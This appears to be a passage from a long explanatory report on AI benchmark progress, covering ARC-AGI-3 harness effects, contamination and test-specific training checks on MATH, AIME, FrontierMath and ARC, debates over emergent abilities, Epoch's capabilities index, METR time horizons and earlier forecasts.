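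Harnesses built specifically for the games go further. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, a 2026 study of an agent's notes and scripts, the agent writes the game's rules as code and runs them against the recorded history. A mismatch shows that a rule is wrong, much as a failed example does in a refinement loop. A coding agent that could search its full game log scored 50.2% on the public games in March 2026, when official scores started below 1%. By July, two systems that checked their rules against past play had reached 99% or more, according to ARC Prize. Their developers reported these scores themselves, on games anyone could study. Banwait's system also cleared 143 of 183 public levels but did poorly on the hidden games, so public scores can be unreliable.

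### Two readings of the low scores

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra under both its standard harness and OpenAI's settings, on the semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's settings | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
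| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

In the standard harness, the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. ARC Prize does not explain why. With private reasoning switched off, the model may do more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At the low setting, it would think briefly in private and lose the result after each move. The high cost of the run without reasoning fits this explanation, but it could also mean that the model played more moves. Chance may also have contributed, since ARC Prize gives only one score per setting.

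One reading of the table is that the standard harness hid an ability the model already had. The weights were the same under both harnesses, and OpenAI's settings were cheaper, so extra computing power can't explain the difference. OpenAI also didn't design those settings for these games. Chollet accepted this point, and according to The Decoder, he considered general-purpose settings acceptable if every customer could use them and the company clearly reported them and their cost. The human baseline also supports this reading, because the testers had no scratch pad but could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

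ARC Prize considers deciding what to remember part of the ability. The standard harness supplies everything a player needs, but the model must choose what to write down, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. Models differ in this skill. GPT-6 Astra invented a compact shorthand for its notes, recording positions, controls and unfinished plans. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness, but Astra leads by 100% to 97.7% in ARC Prize's main results table, which seems to use each provider's own settings.

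*Continual-ARC* (2026) found that both the harness and the model can cause memory failures. Its agents saw ARC-AGI-1 tasks more than once and could save what they had learned. One agent stored a rule for every task, but its harness showed the model only six stored entries, chosen before the next task was known. The model received the right rule only 40 of the 154 times a task came back. Another agent never moved anything into its long-term memory.

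The higher score is more useful for predicting what AI systems can do in practice, because a company that deploys an agent will choose the harness that works. The standard score is more useful for predicting how well a model will perform when nobody has arranged its memory for it.

### How much of a gap comes from the measurement

The next table compares scores for the same model under a plain set-up and a better one. The last column gives the share of the shortfall from 100% that the better set-up removed.

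| Model | Test | Plain set-up | Better set-up | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | 43% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, public | 13.3% | 38.3% | 29% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | ARC-AGI-3 | 49.8% | 97.5% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 99.9% | Over 99% |

The better set-up closed about a third of the gap for the three weaker models and nearly all of it for the two strongest. The share closed also depends on the human level chosen for comparison. Against OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester, the new settings closed about 70% of GPT-5.6 Sol's gap. The first two rows come from loops that made many extra attempts, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 settings mostly stopped the model from losing its own work.

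However, better measurement doesn't explain the whole rise. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. But the score in the standard harness still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, and most of that improvement came from the model. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games in OpenAI's test, where it also had retained reasoning and compaction.

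## Checks for leaked test questions and test-specific training

A model can look stronger than it is if its training data contained test questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. Developers train models on web data, which includes old contest papers with worked solutions, so almost any score on an older mathematics test may be inflated. ARC's hidden tasks are harder to leak, but a developer can still train a model on thousands of puzzles of the same kind.

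### How researchers look for contamination

The cleanest check uses questions that nobody had written when the model's training ended. The *MathArena* team tests models on each new contest within hours or, at most, a few days. The team points out that training a model takes much longer than that, so a company is unlikely to have trained on the questions before the test, though it could in theory. The *MathArena* leaderboard flags every model released after the contest it is tested on.

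Even a new contest can contain old questions. The team searched the web and found that 8 of the 30 questions on the 2025 AIME had already appeared in a similar form. It found 1 in 30 for HMMT, a harder tournament that Harvard and MIT students organise. Most of these questions were easier ones, and the team thinks they did not affect the overall results.

Another check is to alter an old question slightly. One MATH problem asks for how many whole numbers *n* above 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power. The answer is 7, because *n* can be any divisor of 24 except 1. If the exponent changes to 36, the answer becomes 8. A model that has memorised the old answer will still say 7, but one that has memorised the method will count the divisors of 36 and say 8. Altered copies can therefore expose memorised answers, but a good score on them doesn't prove that a model never saw the originals. *MathArena*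 uses new contests instead, because altered copies call for the same reasoning as the originals.

Test makers can also keep their questions secret. That works only if nobody with access trains on them, but testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it. Secrecy makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find, which may be one reason the errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems lasted until 2026.

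### Memorised questions in MATH and AIME

*Reasoning or Memorization?* provides the most direct evidence of contamination. It gave models only the first part of each question and let them continue. The table shows how often a model reproduced the rest word for word after seeing the first 60%.

| Source of the questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 54.6% | 3.8% |
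| AMC, the round before AIME | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Alibaba released the Qwen model in 2024, before the last two sets existed. Qwen correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH questions without being given their endings, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Good reasoning can't explain so many correct answers to incomplete questions. A sister model, Qwen2.5-7B, received only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", then wrote out the rest of the question about 2²⁴ and solved it.

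The same researchers think leaked questions explain why random rewards seemed to teach Qwen mathematics. They generated new arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations, so the model could not have memorised them. On these problems, rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse. The evidence that Qwen had memorised MATH questions is very strong, but the arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that memory caused the gains from random rewards. Long calculations also need different skills from contest problems, so a habit that helps with contest problems, such as the Python-writing that Shao and colleagues noticed, might not help with arithmetic.

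*MathArena* looked for inflated AIME scores across many models. The 2024 exam might have been easier than the 2025 one, so the team used human results to adjust for difficulty. After this adjustment, a model should match about the same percentile of students in both years. Many models scored higher than expected on the 2024 exam, often by 10 to 20 points, and QwQ-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model, did so by about 40. The same comparison for HMMT showed a much smaller gap, probably because fewer people repost its questions.

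These figures allow a rough correction to the 65-point rise in single-attempt scores on the 2024 AIME between GPT-4o and o1. Subtracting 10 to 20 points from o1's score and nothing from GPT-4o's leaves a gain of 45 to 55 points, or about 70% to 85% of the original. The true correction for o1 could be smaller or larger, since the inflation varied a lot between models.

Results on newer contests confirm that the jump was real. On the February 2025 HMMT, models released before September 2024 scored under 10%, and scores rose sharply with o1 and its successors. The highest scores on the 2025 contests are less reliable. GPT-5 and Grok 4 averaged over 90% across four contests, but both were released after those contests, so their training data could have included the questions.

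The jump in written proofs is the easiest to defend. When Petrov and colleagues tested models on the new 2025 USAMO problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% and most of the others scored under 5%. Four months later, two experimental systems scored 83% on the new 2025 IMO problems. Leaked questions can't explain that gain because both sets of problems were new, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the contests had different problems and markers. Public models were still well behind the experimental systems. In *MathArena*, six public models each wrote 32 proofs for every IMO problem and submitted the one they judged best, and the top model, GPT-5, scored 38%.

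Of the mathematics gains, the rise on MATH from 60% to 95% is the weakest evidence of real improvement, because the questions had been public since 2021 and the Qwen results show how much of the set a model can memorize. Today's models could very likely solve most of MATH without having seen it, since models have now solved much harder, newer problems. But that later success doesn't show how much of o1's score in 2024 came from memory.

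### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath's problems were hidden from the public but not from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems. It has the solutions to all but 50, for which it gets only the questions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that an AI company was funding the work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the funding became public only when OpenAI announced o3's score in December 2024. Epoch had not yet finished the set of 50, so nobody could use it to check that score.

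OpenAI said o3 had solved 25% of FrontierMath, but the released model solved about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025 (Dataconomy, 2025). OpenAI's published results had also included a lower score, which matched Epoch's. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had said the higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings".

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more compute or a different selection of problems (OpenAI ran 180 and Epoch ran 290). The selection can't explain the whole difference. Epoch's score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers, and even if all 29 were among OpenAI's 180, the score there would be only 16%. The released o3 was also a different model from the one announced.

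OpenAI's smaller model, o3-mini, showed the same pattern. Glazer, who led the FrontierMath project at Epoch, noted that OpenAI had announced two very different scores for it and that Epoch's own test gave 11%. Glazer had the reasoning from the high-scoring run. It was extremely long, and the model caught many of its own mistakes, which looks more like heavy use of compute than recall of stored answers. But Glazer was fairly sure that no member of the public could get such performance from the model.

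Epoch AI later compared how OpenAI's models performed on problems the company had and on problems it didn't have. The table gives Epoch's reported results for GPT-5.4 Pro from early 2026.

| Part of FrontierMath | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch withholds the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. On Tiers 1–3, the results are compatible with anything from no advantage from access to one of about 25 points. Tier 4 is the better test because Epoch AI withholds both the questions and the solutions for its held-out problems, and the model did better on those problems. Epoch had found something similar for GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight Tier 4 problems, five of them from the withheld set.

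Access also can't explain how well other companies' models do, because only OpenAI has the problems. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on both parts of the corrected test, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

GPT-6 Astra's score that September is too high for OpenAI's access to some of the problems to have mattered much. Epoch removed seven Tier 4 problems in June, so if it has otherwise kept the same split between shared and withheld problems, at least 13 of the 20 withheld ones should remain. Astra missed only one private problem, so it must have solved at least 12 that OpenAI did not have. In mathematics, most of the AIME gain and essentially all of the gains in proofs and on FrontierMath Tier 4 hold up on new or withheld problems. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much access helped with o3's original 25%.

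### o3-preview and the public ARC tasks

ARC Prize scores commercial models on tasks it has not published, so a model can't look up the answers, but it can still train on the public tasks. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 tasks. This was within the rules, since Chollet and colleagues describe that set as a way for solvers to learn the format and basic concepts. But when ARC Prize announced the result, it had not tested a version of the model without this training, so it could not tell how much of the score depended on the training.

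The released o3, which had no direct ARC training, scored lower than the earlier version, but it also had less compute and different tuning, so any of these differences could explain the lower score.

o3-preview shows little sign of having memorised the public evaluation tasks, which are separate from the training tasks. With six samples per task, it scored 7 points higher on them than on the semi-private set, and with 1,024 samples it scored 4 points higher. The semi-private set has only 100 tasks, so differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

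### Covering a test without copying it

ARC files store each colour as a digit, and the usual display shows 3 as green and 6 as magenta. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think in late 2025, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning used these colour names correctly, even though the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model's training data must have contained a lot of ARC material. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the model had seen any hidden task. The public tasks and much discussion of them are online, so ordinary web text might be enough to teach a model the colour code.

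The *ARC-AGI-3* paper sets out how training could raise scores on hidden tasks without any leak. A developer could run this loop:

1. A model invents new puzzles in the ARC style.
2. It tries to solve them.
3. A program checks the answers.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones.

*ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this loop could produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover the range of possible tasks densely. The model would then have practised on something very close to each hidden task, even without seeing the task itself, and would need little or none of the ability to adapt that ARC is supposed to measure. This works only if the hidden tasks resemble the public ones, as they did in the first two versions of ARC.

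Chollet's 2019 objection to gaining skill through unlimited practice also applies to test-specific training on ARC itself. ARC Prize believes this training happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether developers had done it on purpose, nor could they estimate its effect on the scores.

The contest entries suggest that a large amount of practice data is not enough on its own. NVARC's small model scored only 24% on ARC-AGI-2 despite training on millions of practice samples, and Nguyen and Trinh's extra synthetic puzzles brought no clear benefit. A much larger model might learn more from the same practice, so these results weaken the argument but don't refute it.

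### ARC-AGI-3 as a test of the argument

ARC Prize designed its third test to make this kind of preparation harder. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, they treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

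Scores on the public games are therefore poor evidence. ARC Prize published a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* reports almost the same score for a system that does play the games, but the team used another model or setting to rerun every game on which the system scored below 80, and kept the better result. Preparation for one game may not help with the next. With a harness that researchers had built around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

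If reasoning models had done well on the earlier tests only because of dense practice, they should have done badly on the private games. They did at first, when the best of four leading models scored 0.5% in March 2026. But the games also required exploration, which the older puzzles did not, and the standard harness probably lowered the models' scores, as OpenAI's later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol suggest. So the low scores at launch are consistent with the dense-practice argument but don't confirm it.

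GPT-6 Astra's September scores on the semi-private games are harder to reconcile with the argument. ARC Prize reported 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. A developer who had generated thousands of imitations of the 25 public games would have missed many of the mechanics in the semi-private ones, and OpenAI's general-purpose settings would not have supplied the missing mechanics.

OpenAI could still have trained Astra on a much wider range of invented games. A game reports when the player completes a level, so the same loop of inventing, solving and checking would work. The foundation says its official leaderboard tries to discount this kind of preparation, but the foundation can't inspect a company's training data. OpenAI's public summary of Astra's training content lists sources such as web text, source code and scientific material, which are too broad to show whether Astra was trained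 on such games.

A leak is also possible, because every official test of a commercial model sends the semi-private games to its developer. ARC Prize considers the risk small. The offline contests avoid it by using a separate, fully private set. The winning entries in 2026 scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Builders had prepared these entries specifically for ARC, so the scores show only that AI systems can solve unseen tasks of this kind with practice.

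The large ARC gains therefore all appear on hidden tasks, and for the second and third tests, most of the gain also appears on tasks that no AI company has received. How much of the gain came from practice on similar puzzles is unknown. Measuring that would require two versions of the same model, one trained without any ARC-like material, and only a developer could make them.

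## Statistical evidence on whether the jumps were sudden

Most of the gains in contest mathematics and on ARC hold up on problems the models had not seen. But a large gain in score can come from a much smaller gain in ability, because percentage scores rarely rise evenly with ability. Judging how sudden the jumps were requires a measure that rises evenly with ability.

### How a score can exaggerate a change

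Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and any wrong step makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, solves the problem with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. At 99% per step, the probability is 82%. The table shows how this probability changes as the per-step error rate keeps halving.

| Errors per step | Chance of solving a 20-step problem |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.004% |
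| 20% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 2.5% | 60% |
| 1.25% | 78% |

If the error rate on each step of a long problem halved every year, the score would stay near zero for a long time and then rise 24 points in each of two successive years. Someone who saw only the score would look for a breakthrough in those two years, but there wouldn't be one, because the error rate would be falling at the same pace as before.

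The same arithmetic shows how one real change could cause a jump. If a model makes mistakes in 10% of its steps but learns to notice and repair nine out of ten of them, its effective error rate falls to 1% and its score rises from 12% to 82%. OpenAI says its training taught o1 to correct its own mistakes, so this may be close to what happened in 2024.

A test also exaggerates change when its questions are all about equally hard. Exam designers often model the chance of a right answer with a logistic curve:

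chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%, and each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The next table compares a narrow test, whose questions all have difficulty 0, with a broad one, whose questions are split equally among difficulties −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8.

| Ability | Narrow test | Broad test |
|---|---|---|
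| −4 | 2% | 30% |
| −2 | 12% | 40% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 60% |
| 4 | 98% | 70% |

Scores on the narrow test go from near zero to near the maximum, while scores on the broad one rise 40 points. FrontierMath Tier 4 is closer to the narrow test because Epoch AI wanted it to contain only research-level problems. Some of the fast rise in its scores therefore comes from its design.

### The mirage argument and its critics

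Researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which seemed to appear suddenly once models passed a certain size. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. In the GPT-3 family, for example, accuracy seemed to leap on tasks with long answers, where every part had to be right. When they rescored the same models with measures that give credit for nearly correct answers, they found mostly smooth improvement. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they allowed that some jumps could be genuine.

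ARC's scoring rule could well produce this effect, since one wrong cell fails the whole grid. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a hidden score rises smoothly with model size but the reported result jumps from 0 to 1 when that score reaches a pass mark.

Several later studies found jumps that remain under smoother scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and recorded the probability they gave to the right answer on multiple-choice exams. Although this measure is continuous, it began to climb only after the model's general error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. On long addition problems, the models fell into two clusters,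 even under a continuous error measure. This resembles the all-or-nothing learning that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues saw in their puzzle games.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that the criterion for a jump can also be too strict. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would fall below Schaeffer and colleagues' cut-off, though most people would call the last step a jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the choice of measure also depends partly on what counts as mastering the task. For example, a nearly correct proof is of little use to someone who needs a correct one.

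This debate was mainly about bigger models and longer pretraining, not reasoning training, but the same check works on the scores from 2024. On a logistic curve, the logarithm of the odds of success equals ability minus difficulty, so it should rise evenly if ability does. For MATH, it rose by 3.0 in the 38 months up to GPT-4o and by 2.5 in the four months from GPT-4o to o1, which is about eight times the earlier pace. In raw percentage points, the increase in pace was smaller, at six times, so the scoring rule does not explain the jump. Memorised questions and the long development behind o1 may make the later pace look too high.

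ARC is harder to judge because GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, which is consistent with many low success rates. If GPT-3 would really have solved one task in 10,000, the log odds rose by 6.3 in the four years to GPT-4o and by 4.1 in the seven months from GPT-4o to o3-preview. Under this assumption, which favors the view that progress was gradual, the supposedly stagnant years brought more total progress than the jump did, but at less than a quarter of the pace.

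### Epoch's capabilities index

A single test covers only a narrow range of ability, so tracking progress over years requires combining many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a logistic model. Each AI model gets one ability score and each test gets a difficulty, and Epoch chooses the values that best reproduce the published results. AI models scored on both an old test and a new one link the two. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

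| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 162.5 |

These values come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The newer models Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

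Epoch fitted one line to the record-setting models without reasoning training and another to the reasoning models. The first rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. In the week o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was also higher, at 137.3 compared with about 132.6. That gap of nearly 5 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. The gap is less certain than the change in slope because the 90% ranges around the two lines overlap at that date.

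Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the split more carefully on four measures: the general index, METR's time horizons (explained below), a mathematics index and WeirdML, an index of unusual machine-learning tasks. The mathematics index combined the hardest MATH problems, FrontierMath, practice AIME papers and new contests. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. For three of the four measures, including mathematics, the best description was a one-off jump plus a trend two to three times as steep.

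WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, a setup developers have not been training for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

The cause is harder to establish than the change itself. Over the same few months, developers increased reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning and used more computation for each answer. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and found that the pace rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year. The three measures on which progress sped up also focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

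Progress may have sped up again since. In an assessment of Anthropic, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, estimated that they were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (discussed in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed most of the speedup to AI systems doing AI research, so it is probably not a late effect of the first reasoning models.

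### METR's time horizons

Index points mean little to most people, and METR's own measure uses minutes and hours instead. METR has skilled professionals attempt software, machine-learning and security tasks and takes the typical time of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks several times and fits a logistic curve:

log odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time)

Here α reflects the model's ability and β reflects how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the time a human needs for a task on which the model's predicted success rate is 50%. It does not measure how long the model works, which is usually much less.

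The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Horizons for 80% reliability were about a fifth as long but grew at a similar rate.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 1 hour |
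| o3 | Apr 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | About a work week |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used 228 tasks. METR (2026) later fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered its recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. The Opus 4.6 estimate had a wide 95% range, 5 to 66 hours, because few tasks were long enough to challenge the model. By May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours (METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

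In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's update. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The work-week figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months.

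In its January analysis, METR estimated the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Progress on this measure therefore also sped up, but without a sudden jump. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that doubling was faster in 2025 but that there were no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning.

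*How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, each extra task a new model solves will almost automatically continue the exponential line. This is partly right, since under that curve, solving a few more tasks multiplies a model's estimated time horizon. But the curve does not determine how soon the next model will solve those tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out that the fit does not use release dates, and they do not dispute the exponential growth.

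Nguyen and Fithian's own, more specific criticism is that for AI systems, tasks that take a person 2 minutes are hardly easier than tasks that take 30. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The best models crossed most of that easier range between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but their other results are evidence that the speed-up was not an illusion. Nguyen and Fithian also computed an ability score without using human times, and after rescaling it was almost identical to METR's published trend, so the trend still tracks ability well even though the minutes can mislead in that range.

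The estimated growth rate is more robust than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

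A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, so a model's chance of solving any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always solved about a third of them, always failed another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The 20-step example assumes independent errors, but most of these failures clearly were not independent.

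### Mathematics and visual tasks on the same scale

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to nine existing benchmarks, using published scores and often rough estimates of how long the tasks take people. By mid-2025, contest mathematics, science questions and programming all had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Contest mathematics was towards the fast end of this group, with its horizon doubling about every three months on practice AIME papers.

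Tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, but were improving at a similar rate, about two years behind. One likely reason for the gap is inaccurate mouse clicks, which the designers of one such test blamed for 75% of the failures they examined. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months. For questions about videos, METR found too weak a link between length and difficulty to calculate a sensible horizon. METR did not include ARC, and warned that puzzles designed to be harder for AI than for people may not represent useful work.

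METR's figures also show why AIME scores rose so fast. Its researcher assumed that the hardest of the 15 questions takes five times as long as the easiest, and adjusted for how often a strong student gets each one right, from 98% for the first to 10% for the last. If the adjustment means dividing by the success rate, as it did for another benchmark, the questions range from about 5 minutes to about 4 hours, or 5.6 doublings. At three months per doubling, models would progress from the easiest question to the hardest in 17 months. The best models' scores rose from 9% to about 92% in the 15 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

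### Contest problems by difficulty

If ability rose along a single scale, models should have mastered easier problems before harder ones. Epoch AI's difficulty ratings for contest problems allow a rough test of this. They combine Art of Problem Solving's general scale with ratings of individual olympiad problems by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. AIME questions are rated from 2 to 6, and USAMO and IMO problems from 7 to 9.

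As expected, AI systems solved easier problems before harder ones. In May 2024, GPT-4o answered one or two AIME questions correctly, fewer than the three questions rated 2 for difficulty. By August 2025, scores were nearly perfect on problems rated up to 5 and fell as difficulty rose. No system solved a problem rated 9, and the best score on one of them was half a point out of seven. The gold-level systems had solved IMO problems rated as high as 8, and xAI reported that its Grok 4 Heavy had solved the two USAMO problems with that rating. AI earned full marks at the IMO in July 2026.

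The timing was much less even. Models took more than three years to reach the bottom of this scale, then only 14 months to get from there to rating 8. Between ratings 6 and 7, the questions not only get harder but also change from numerical answers to written proofs, where scores jumped separately between March and July 2025. Only four problems are rated 8 and two are rated 9, too few to show whether progress on the last levels was gradual or sudden.

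### What the trends showed in advance

In mid-2024, there was good reason to expect from the underlying measures that models would master AIME, but not so soon. At the seven-month doubling time METR had measured for software, crossing the exam's 5.6 doublings would have taken 39 months from GPT-4o, until August 2027, but models did it about two years earlier. Similarly, the trend line on Epoch's index for models without reasoning training reaches about 144 when extended to June 2026, while the best model scored 162.5. The line for reasoning models had passed 144 early in 2025.

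By early 2025 the new rate of progress was becoming visible, and later results were less surprising. Epoch's index has risen roughly in a straight line since then, and models have kept mastering contest levels in order of difficulty. But forecasts based on this trend depend on training methods staying the same. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, found that a trend-based forecast for the end of 2026 looked too low within two months.

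Forecasts were further off for the time horizon on tasks that models solve without writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, researchers expected this horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

Reasoning training and the extra computation that came with it therefore very probably about doubled the rate of improvement in mathematics and programming, and added a smaller one-off gain. The change looked more abrupt in the scores than it was. The evidence is weaker for ARC, because none of these studies places the puzzles on a common scale, and nobody could have predicted the date of o3-preview's result from a trend line.

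## Forecasts made before the jumps

From 2021 onwards, several groups asked people to predict AI scores by a set date, with rules fixed in advance for settling each question. These predictions show how well people anticipated the jumps, and whether they underestimated AI in general or only certain abilities.

### MATH scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had just released the MATH problems, paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. About 60 to 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MMLU, the second test in the table, has multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level.

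| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the range that the forecasters had considered 90% likely. For MATH, they expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt found even that pace surprisingly fast, but the actual score was 69.6% in June 2023. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?*, put a similar question to users of Metaculus, another forecasting site. It resolved at 94.8%, six months before the date for which Hypermind's forecasters had expected 52%.

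Low pay and a clumsy interface may have hurt the forecasts. The average payout was about $80 per test, and the site limited how much uncertainty people could express. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record that could express as much uncertainty as it wanted. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50% by 2026, and Minerva passed 50% in 2022.

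The size of the miss depended partly on luck. Google released Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the forecast came due. If Google had waited a day, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

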